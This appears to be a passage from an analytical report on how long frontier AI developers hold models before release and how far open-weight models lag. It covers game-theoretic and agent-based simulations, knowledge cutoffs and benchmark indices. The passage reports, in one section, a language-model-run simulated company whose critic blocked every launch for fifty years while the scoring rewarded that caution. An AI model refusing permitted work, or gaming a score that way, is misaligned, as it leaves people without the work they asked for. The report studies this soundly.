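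Inequality between the players is a bigger problem. When one developer opens its model, a different rival may become its best competitor, which makes the equilibrium conditions "highly sensitive" to every number in the game. Mladenovic and colleagues therefore use a cruder condition that holds whoever the best competitor is. A developer will open its model if it gains more from outside contributors than any single rival gains from the release. This condition leaves many cases undecided, but it needs much less information.

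Rule changes can make any calibration outdated. For example, a law requiring a 90-day wait before release would immediately lengthen the preparation delay. Such changes are hard to foresee, but once they happen, their direct effect is often easy to calculate because a fixed wait adds a known number of days.

Unmeasured numbers are most problematic when a conclusion flips at some threshold, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* addresses this by giving readers sliders to set their own chance of catastrophe and see the result. *The Oracle's Gambit* uses a panel of language models to estimate how capable successive AI models were. Giving defenders early access remained the lab's best choice across the whole range of estimates. This is a stronger result than one that holds for a single set of numbers, but language models may share errors, in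 which case the range of plausible values is wider than the panel's.

### Simulations with many kinds of actor

In an agent-based model, researchers program the actors with rules and let them interact, rather than solving a game. Dave and colleagues' simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a media actor, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each month, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product. The developers, regulator and funders follow simple rules in one version, and language models make their decisions in the other.

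In one run, the leading developer had a critical safety incident, which a two-firm release game would not include, and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month. The main experiment tested what happens when benchmark designers keep their questions and scoring weights private. When language models made the decisions, privacy narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. On 12 of the 13, the gap changed in the same direction in the rule-based version.

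The two versions agreed less well on market structure. In a small comparison, market concentration moved in opposite directions with rule-based planners and with language models. Release timing depends on market structure, so this disagreement is a reason for caution about using such a simulation to estimate the lag. The simulated developers also cannot hold back a finished model. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market".

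Actors in agent-based models can also copy whatever works. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compares such a model with the choices of real people. In each round, pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to at most 10, 60 or 90 percent.

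Participants played no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Their choices did depend on the opponent's last move and who was ahead, but the researchers looked for these patterns only after the planned tests had failed. The researchers' model reproduced the broad differences between risk levels, but to get the best fit they had to give success 1/200 as much influence on which strategies spread as in their standard version. A model in which players respond sharply to payoffs would have predicted these participants' behavior poorly, and executives with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently from both.

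### Language models as players

Language models can play the companies and respond to news, threats and promises that no fixed rule covers. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Before interpreting any choices, the researchers tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

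Newer models can probably follow the game much better, but that would not make them good stand-ins for companies. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for humans. A simulated industry would therefore look cautious or reckless depending on the model used. Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven types, human play included all eleven and Claude Opus 5's included two.

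Simulations could be tested against history, but language models' training data already includes what happened. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) used language models to run a simulated technology company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040, and compared its decisions in the first six with what really happened. The company's scores rose over time, but the language model judging the decisions also found more signs of hindsight in the later ones. The scores may therefore have risen only because the models drew more on later events in their training data.

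One of Ghosh's four simulated companies had a critic that set strict numerical conditions for every project. The company never launched a product in fifty years, yet it got the highest scores for the historical periods because the scoring rewarded caution. A long delay in a simulation of AI releases could likewise come from the instructions or the scoring and have little to do with competition.

### Role-playing by people

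In the board game Intelligence Rising, people play governments and technology companies in a race to advanced AI. A game takes four to five hours. Co-creator Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked. Players can bargain, bluff and propose agreements that no programmer anticipated. Gruetzemacher also said that race conditions in the game are "very sensitive" to changes of power in the United States.

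Such games are good at revealing options and misunderstandings, but poor at estimating probabilities. The newsletter Import AI (2024) quotes the game's designers as saying that even after players agree to slow down until AI is safe, a dice roll usually helps decide the ending. The designers set the odds for that roll. Published accounts of the game do not compare its results with later events, and it would be hard to estimate a distribution of release dates from a few dozen sessions with different players.

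### What would count as validation

A simulation has to pass some basic tests before its predictions are worth checking. The program must apply its own rules correctly, and any language models in it must understand the game. Results should stay the same when only the wording changes. Pham and colleagues require these checks before interpreting any behaviour.

Next, the simulation should reproduce facts that nobody used to build it. The release game roughly matches how often developers release, but not how rarely the lead changes. The match on release rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real rate is one reason for choosing a low cost.

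The best test of a simulation is whether it predicts events that have not happened yet. Dave and colleagues agree that this is the highest standard and say their own simulation falls short of it. For the release game, someone could fix every parameter now, publish the expected number of releases for each leading developer over the next year, and later compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of a simple forecast that last year's rates will continue. If the simulation does no better, its extra detail does not improve the forecast. Simulations with language-model players need a test period that begins after the models' training data ends.

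One year might not be enough to test predictions about release rates. Three developers would make 12 releases in total if each made four a year, and 18 if each made six. If releases came at random times, a total of 12 would typically vary by three or four through chance alone, so a one-year test could only just distinguish the two rates. Testing predictions about the release lag is harder still, because companies would also have to disclose when each model first worked.

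A predicted limit is easier to test than a predicted date, because a single clear violation counts against it. But the limit must be tight enough that developers could plausibly break it. We would learn nothing from a prediction that no leading developer will go ten years without a release, because it would pass every test.

### How long a firm can afford to wait

The release game can give such a limit even when it has no equilibrium. Suppose a release costs 3 percent of the market's annual revenue, and a firm plans to leave eight months between releases. If it added another release after four months, it would spend the next four months selling a model that is 0 to 3 months old instead of 4 to 7.

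The firm gains least from the extra release if the rival is always at the frontier. Even then, the release raises the firm's market share by 20, 18, 16 and 14 percentage points in those four months. At a profit margin of 60 percent, that is worth about 3.5 percent of annual market revenue, which is more than the release costs. So the firm should not wait eight months, whatever the rival's release dates.

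The same calculation gives these limits at other costs:

| Release cost | Longest interval between a firm's releases that can be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2 months |
| 0.6–0.8% | 3 months |
| 1% | 3 months |
| 2% | 5 months |
| 3% | 7 months |

These limits follow from the game's published formula but do not appear in the paper. At costs below 1 percent, where the game settles, they equal the intervals that Zhang, Zhang and Xu computed. They still hold between 1 and 3 percent, where best responses cycle.

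The estimates also change gradually when the inputs change. If customers responded half as strongly to capability, the limit would rise from three months to five at a cost of 1 percent, and from seven months to nine or ten at a cost of 3 percent. An error in the strength of customers' response would therefore make the estimate less accurate but would not reverse it, whereas a small error in the hazard can reverse the result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

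The calculation assumes that the rival keeps to its release dates. If the rival answered an extra release with one of its own, the extra release would earn less, and a longer wait might be worthwhile. The calculation also covers only firms that want to maximise profit from sales, and a developer may have other reasons to keep its best model to itself.

### Which claims survive

The competition is too complex for a simulation to predict who will lead, exactly when models will be released, or whether developers will agree to slow down. Complexity is a much weaker objection to the claim that a developer that depends on sales cannot go long between releases. The claim that costlier releases mean longer waits also survives the objection, because it holds across the release game's results and in the simpler calculation with a single firm. The upper limit on the release lag, *x* + *d* + *m*, survives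 too, because it is only a sum of three terms.

But the games limit only *m*, the time between releases, and not *d*, the preparation delay, or *x*, the distance between the research frontier and the nearest developer that keeps releasing. The leaks described in Lawfare are a reason to expect *x* to be small, since followers can copy much of what a leader discovers. We have to estimate *x* and *d* from the historical record.

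## Reading release dates

Companies announce releases to the day, so the end of the preparation delay is easy to date. The start is harder, partly because a model does not begin to work at a single moment. It goes through roughly these stages:

1. The developer collects the last of the training text. The date of that text is the model's knowledge cutoff.
2. Pretraining ends. The model has learned from most of the text and can continue any passage, but it is not yet an assistant.
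3. Post-training, in which the model practises answering questions and doing tasks, produces a version that does useful work.
4. Staff across the company start using it.
5. Outside testers get access.
6. The developer releases it.

The preparation delay starts at stage 3, but companies seldom publish the date of that stage. Counting from stage 1 or 2 usually gives an upper bound on the delay, and counting from stage 4 or 5 gives a lower bound.

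### One model, several delays

The choice of starting point can change the estimated lag from months to days. For OpenAI's o1, Buck and Anders count ten months because its forerunner, a project known as Q\*, existed by November 2023. But that was an early research result, and o1 itself may have been much younger. METR got access to o1-preview only on 3 September 2024, nine days before the launch. Counting from then omits all of OpenAI's earlier work.

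GPT-4's pretraining ended in August 2022, seven months before its release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model that same month, so measuring the lag from either event gives the same result.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between January and April 2024. Anthropic released one version in June 2024 and an improved one under the same name in October. If Amodei meant the June version, the delay between training and release was two to five months. If he meant the October version, it was six to nine. He also didn't make clear whether "training" included post-training.

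Most of the recent dates are for outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects them from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so a few details may be wrong.

Claude Mythos Preview is the only recent model with a published date for first internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff got an early version after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 mentions "extensive internal use" before release but does not give a start date. The closest substitute for that date is the end of Fable 5's training data, which Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists as January 2026.

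| Period | Model | Starting point | Start | Release | Preparation delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | GPT-4 | End of pretraining | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| History | GPT-4o | Outside testing | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | At least 2.5 months | miclchen |
| History | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | January–April 2024 | June 2024 | 2–5 months (6–9 for the October version) | Amodei's remark |
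| History | o1 | Forerunner exists | November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| History | o1-preview | Outside testing | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | At least 9 days | miclchen |
| 2025 | OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal result | July 2025 | None by 28 August 2025 | Unfinished | AI Frontiers |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Outside testing | 10 July | 7 August | At least 4 weeks | miclchen |
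| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside testing | 22 September | 29 September | At least 7 days | miclchen |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testing | 13 November | 24 November | At least 11 days | miclchen |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testing | 24 January | 5 February | At least 12 days | miclchen |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | 24 February | 7 April (restricted) | 6 weeks | Anthropic |
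| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Outside testing | 2 April | 23 April | At least 3 weeks | miclchen |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | End of training data | January | 9 June | At most 4–5 months | Anthropic |

Much of the apparent fall in delays from months to days comes from differences in where the count starts. Most of the older cases start early in development, while most of the recent ones start with outside testing. If we count only from outside testing, OpenAI's delay fell from about seven months for GPT-4 to two and a half months for GPT-4o and nine days for o1-preview, then rose to three or four weeks for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures fit Buck and Anders's view that companies used to wait longer, but they aren't evidence that delays kept shrinking after 2024. Testing periods can also change for other reasons, such as a company deciding to involve outsiders later.

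Outside rules could set a minimum delay. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says a testing period of at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most serious risks. Among the models in the table released since the code appeared in July 2025, GPT-5 is the only one outsiders had for that long before release. The 12 days for Opus 4.6 overstate how long testers had, since the UK's AI Security Institute got three working days.

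### Three corrections

A model usually improves while its developer prepares it. What Anthropic's staff got in February was the first early version of Mythos Preview, and most of the results in the system card come from the final one. Suppose the frontier gains 2 points a month and preparation takes six weeks. A model that stayed the same would be 3 points behind the frontier on release. If post-training added 1 point in those weeks, it would be only 2 points behind, the same as after a delay of one month. In general, if a model gains *q* points during a preparation of *d* months and the frontier gains *v* points a month, the delay that matters for the release lag is

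*d* − *q*/*v*.

Averaging the delays of released models alone underestimates the typical delay, because it leaves out models that are still waiting. When OpenAI's experimental model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI Frontiers reported that its release was still months away. If so, its delay was at least three months, but a list of released models would omit it until its release, or permanently if it was never released. Suppose a company releases three models after one, two and three months and has a fourth that is still unreleased after six. The average delay is two months for the released models but at least three for all four. The error could be large now, since Mills reports that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think their newest models are too unsafe to release at all.

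The release date can also be ambiguous. Anthropic gave some customers early access to Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June. It suspended access for everyone on 12 June to comply with American export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice in Claude's standing instructions that Willison (2026) reproduced. Dates also differ between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that 11 percent of releases reached the EU later than the United States, or never.

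### What knowledge cutoffs can date

Developers publish knowledge cutoffs for far more models than they publish internal dates. A model cannot have learned from text that did not yet exist, so the finished model must be younger than its newest training text. If *C* is the date of that text, *E* the day outside testers first got the model and *R* its release date, then

*R* − *E* ≤ *d* ≤ *R* − *C*.

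For GPT-5.5, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) lists a cutoff of 1 December 2025 and a release on 23 April 2026, so *R* − *C* is 4.7 months. Outside testing began on 2 April, so the preparation delay was between three weeks and 4.7 months. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives a range of four weeks to ten months, which is too wide to be very useful.

A change in *R* − *C* is not reliable evidence of a change in how long companies hold finished models before releasing them. The table counts from the end of the cutoff month when a developer gives no exact day, and its dates come partly from the software company Temso and partly from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*.

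| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | November 2025 | 13–14 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | December 2025 | 3–4 |
| GPT-5.3 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5–6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 16 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably came from the same pretraining run, or at least the same collection of text, and OpenAI probably had a newer one by December. If these figures measured preparation delays instead, OpenAI would have held back GPT-5.1 for more than a year and then released GPT-5.2 within four months of collecting its data. Google also gives January 2025 as the cutoff for its Gemini 3 models, according to the checklist site Llamaha, and Gemini 3.5 Flash has the same date. Google is unlikely to have held back a finished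 model for 16 months while selling weaker ones.

Some of Anthropic's models also share a cutoff, so a cutoff often dates a family of models better than any one of them. Anthropic gives January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although it released them one after another. In an earlier version of the same help page, it gave August 2025 for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It released those two about three and five months after that date, respectively, but outside testers got each of them less than two weeks before launch.

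Developers also define the cutoff in different ways. Anthropic distinguishes the date of a model's newest training data from the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llamaha lists January 2026 for the newest data and August 2025 for reliable knowledge. This five-month gap is longer than most of the delays the method is supposed to measure, so the reliable date gives a valid but loose maximum for the delay.

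The maximum can also be too low, because a developer can add recent text to a model that already works. This moves the cutoff later but doesn't change when the model first worked. If a model first worked in January, was given new text in March and was released in May, the maximum delay estimated from its cutoff would be two months, though the real delay was four.

Researchers can estimate a model's training cutoff by testing its knowledge instead of relying on the date its developer states. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asks models about dated events, scores each answer from 0 to 2, and uses a statistical method to find the dates after which scores drop sharply. Several models have more than one such date, possibly because their developers added text at different stages of training. On PELCRA's public leaderboard for the benchmark, measured cutoffs often differ from the stated ones by months or even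 years.

A model's knowledge can also end at different dates in different subjects. It may know the cause of Pope Francis's death in April 2025 but not recognise software features that came out after June 2024. People keep writing about an event for months, so a model that finished training soon after the event will have seen little about it and may seem older than it is. Standing instructions can make a model seem newer. For example, Anthropic's notice about the Fable 5 suspension describes events that Claude never saw in training, so someone who asked Claude about them could place its cutoff too late.

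Multiple cutoffs can help date a model. If most of a model's knowledge stops in January but it reliably knows a few things from October, and nothing in its instructions or search tools explains them, the released version was still in training in October or later. That latest date limits the finished model's age more tightly than the official cutoff does, but it doesn't limit how long the company had been using earlier versions internally.

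### Do companies keep finished models ready?

A company could finish a model, hold it until a rival launches one, and then release it to take the attention back. If companies do this routinely, part of the preparation delay is waiting rather than work. Competition makes this less likely, because a finished model earns no sales while it waits. Or, since developers can nearly always find one more thing to improve, a rival's launch may just prompt them to stop and release what they have.

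The timing of Anthropic's releases offers a rough test of whether it responds to its rivals. In the OpenRouter sales data in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 30 frontier models arrived over about 116 weeks. Eight were Anthropic's, and the median one came a week after a rival's. To judge whether that gap is unusually short, we need to know how long it would be if Anthropic ignored its rivals.

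Suppose the other 22 releases came at random times, at a constant average rate. The rate is 22/116, or 0.19 a week, and the chance that more than *t* weeks have passed since the last rival release is e^(−0.19*t*). The median wait is the value of *t* at which this chance is one half:

ln 2 / 0.19 = 3.7 weeks.

Anthropic's median is about a quarter of that. This calculation uses the paper's counts but is not in the paper, and it has several weaknesses.

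There are only eight Anthropic releases, and the data are weekly. If two models arrive in consecutive calendar weeks, the real gap between them can be anything from almost nothing to almost two weeks. The median is within a given limit only if about five of the eight releases are. The middle column below shows how likely that is by chance.

| Longest gap that counts as a week | Chance at a constant rate | Chance if releases speed up |
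|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.5 weeks | 3% | 5% |
| 2 weeks | 7% | 12% |

The right-hand column allows for the faster pace of releases. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) reports that the major labs together released a frontier model every 29 days in 2024, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days in early 2026. When more releases come late in the period, more of them fall close together by chance. If both Anthropic and its rivals sped up in line with these figures, the median random wait would fall from 3.7 weeks to about 3.2, which would weaken the result but not fully explain it.

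A more serious problem is deciding which models count as frontier releases. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang, Zhang and Xu count 62 frontier versions over nearly the same period. If rivals made the same share of those as of the 30, they had about 45 releases, and the median random wait would be only 1.8 weeks. Models in the top quarter for capability arrive at 0.54 a week, which gives a median random wait of 1.3 weeks. So if a launch by any strong rival counts, Anthropic's one week is close to what chance would produce.

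Even if releases do cluster, companies may not be reacting to one another. Several developers may get the same new chips at about the same time, aim for the same conferences or avoid the same holidays. It would help to compare the time from a rival's release to Anthropic's next one with the time from Anthropic's release to the next one by a rival. Shared causes would shorten both, but if Anthropic waited for its rivals and then responded, that would shorten mainly the first. Zhang, Zhang and Xu report only the time from a rival's release to Anthropic's next one.

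The testing dates are better evidence against long waits before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, got one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later, less than two weeks before the launch. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in the month of its release. So developers still had more than one version under test shortly before these launches, although the last changes may have affected safety more than ability. Anthropic described its request to the testers of Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". If the model had been finished for weeks, Anthropic could have given them more time without delaying the release.

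Outside testers got the three Claude models listed just before Mythos Preview in the table 7 to 12 days before release. So if a model came out a week after a rival's, testers would usually have had it by the day the rival launched. The rival's launch could have moved the release by a few days, perhaps a week or two, but it is unlikely to have ended a wait of several months. The longest documented wait since the start of 2026 was Mythos Preview's, and Anthropic kept that model from the public mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

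## Reading benchmark gaps

Companies rarely say when a model first worked, but anyone can test it once it goes on sale. Test scores show how quickly developers catch up with one another's public models. They also show, after a delay, how good some internal models were before their release.

### From test scores to one number

Epoch AI's index combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

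1 / [1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))],

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

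Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. If models that took both test A and test B do worse on A, then A is probably harder. This helps place a new model that took only A and an old one that took only B on the same scale. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range as well as a score. New results shift old scores slightly. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data and 151.0 in September.

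Epoch AI found that the highest public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a 5-point gap is a little over four months. But the record rises in jumps, when companies release models, so looking up when the record passed a given score is more accurate than dividing the gap by the trend.

### Four months or six

Epoch AI looked up those dates for open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it did the following:

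1. Take the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Look back through the models that have held the overall record.
3. Find the last day on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. Count the days since then.

To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on randomly resampled test results. If the open-weight model beat an old record holder in at least 5 percent of the refits, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up. By this rule, the lag averaged four months. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

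The rule is lenient because a model that is probably still worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.0 points. That beat GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 but not the 153.1 with which Gemini 3 Pro took the record on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. However, its range overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's, so it might pass the lenient test. Its lag would then be 4.3 months, counted from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro set the next record.

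The two headline figures, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, don't match well because the four-month figure treats small differences as ties, while the 8 points include them. Gaining 8 points in four months would take a rate of 2 points a month, far above the frontier's trend of 1.2. At the trend rate, 8 points takes nearly seven months, which is close to the strict result.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

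The comparison of open and closed models across 17 benchmarks uses score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, rather than an index. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, crossed several thresholds in January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed them. In the spring of 2026, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

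This method makes no allowance for near misses, so the comparable Epoch AI figure is six months. That figure lies between the public and private results, as expected for an index that includes both kinds of test.

The difference most likely comes from contamination, meaning that models have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in training. Developers of open models seem to rely on this more, perhaps because they have fewer business customers and care more about benchmark scores. One sign of contamination is that a model does much better on public tests than on private ones, or on tests its developer chose than on tests other people chose. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01, but Epoch AI's index scores Kimi K3 slightly lower, at 157.3 against 157.7. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi also thought that the model did better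 on benchmarks than in practice.

Some of the extra lag on private tests may be an artefact. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting services, which sometimes serve them badly. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck. OpenAI had access to part of the private mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which could have raised its scores. However, the comparison suggests that the lag on real work may be even longer.

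### The lag at the end of 2026

By 1 September 2026, the gap on Epoch AI's index had narrowed to 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The lag in months had hardly changed. Kimi K3 was then the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data, and the closed model GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed its score on 5 March. That is a lag of almost six months by the strict rule. The gap in points had narrowed partly because no public model had beaten the record that Claude Fable 5 set in June.

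Mozilla also estimated the lag from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, and got 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so over 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74.

The most recent estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and looked up the first day a public closed model matched each open-weight model's score. This is in effect Epoch AI's strict rule. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

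December's three-month lag is half of Epoch AI's strict average for early 2026, but the lag on any one day depends heavily on when models came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag then grew by a day each day. Three earlier open-weight models, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were between 71 and 130 days behind at release. So the December figure may reflect a good release by Moonshot more than a lasting change.

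Because scores jump from one release to the next, a small error in a score can also cause a large error in the estimated lag. Kimi K2.6 could plausibly have scored as low as 149.4. If it had, the first closed model to match it would have been GPT-5, in August 2025, instead of a model from November, and the strict lag would have been more than eight months instead of five. Averaging over many days, as Epoch AI does, reduces this problem.

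### Hard-to-measure leaders

The best models are the hardest to measure because they get nearly everything right on older tests. By the formula above, models with capabilities of 165 and 170 should score about 98 and 99 percent on ARC-AGI. The gap between them represents more than four months of progress, but a difference of one percentage point is too small to separate them reliably. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to reach this point, known as saturation, within one to three years.

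When benchmarks saturate, scores bunch near 100 percent and ranges at the top of the index are wide. Fable 5's range runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is five and a half months of progress at the trend rate and longer than most of the lags analysts want to measure. GPT-5.1's range covers only 2.3 points, partly because it is close to GPT-5, one of the two fixed models. An internal model better than Fable 5 would be even harder to place unless testers had enough new and difficult benchmarks.

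A single score also hides uneven abilities, so the company that leads overall may trail on a particular skill. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

The open-weight lag varies in the same way. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was 6 to 7 months behind on tests of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for two earlier open-weight models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

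Uneven abilities matter particularly for internal models, because a company could build one that is far ahead at AI research and ordinary at everything else. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field.

High scores do not guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that topped the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

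### How long an advance stays exclusive

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the companies they follow. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Another frontier company should therefore catch up faster than open-weight developers do.

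The table lists each model that set a public record from September 2024 onward, and how long it took a different company to release one that scored at least as high. The waits are calculated from published release dates and Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026.

| Record holder | Score | Release | First match by another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
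| o1 | 142.7 | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 31 March 2025 | o3 | 16 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | 10 June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
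| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The median wait is 3.4 months, and the longest is seven. Gemini 3 Pro alone ended four of the twelve waits, so they are not independent cases. Some of the long waits also depend on tiny score differences. Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days.

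Copying takes too long to explain the shortest waits. A company reproducing a rival's new method must work out what the rival did, train a model and prepare it for release, and Epoch AI suggests three months for the training alone. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days, so its development must have been well advanced before OpenAI's launch. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.5 Pro secret, Fable 5 would probably have arrived at about the same time. An advance that rivals are already close to making therefore stays exclusive for only a few months, even if the company that made it first does not release it.

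A developer could keep a new idea to itself for longer if rivals have not thought of it, because they may start work only when they learn that it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Both periods began when the developer showed its system. If a company kept such an idea secret for a year and rivals then needed five months to reproduce it, the company would have had it to itself for 17 months.

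Secrecy also prevents distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold. A sign of distillation is that a model nearly equals its teacher on some tests but falls far short on others. A small model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 93 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with R1's 97, but 49 percent on the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA, compared with R1's 72. The open-weight lags come from a period when followers could buy access to almost every leading model, so they would probably grow if the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models.

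Mythos Preview offers a partial test of whether restricting access to a model keeps its abilities exclusive for longer. Anthropic announced it as the first model able to build complete software attacks by itself. Five months later, in September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could do the same. GLM-5.3 had come out in August, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), so the actual gap was four to five months, not much longer than usual. The test is only partial because the closely related Fable 5 had been on sale since June, and Zhipu AI could have learned from its outputs.

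### What public scores leave out

None of these lags measures how much better companies' internal models are than their public ones. If OpenAI had an internal model throughout 2026 that was 10 points better than anything it sold, every score and wait in the table would be the same.

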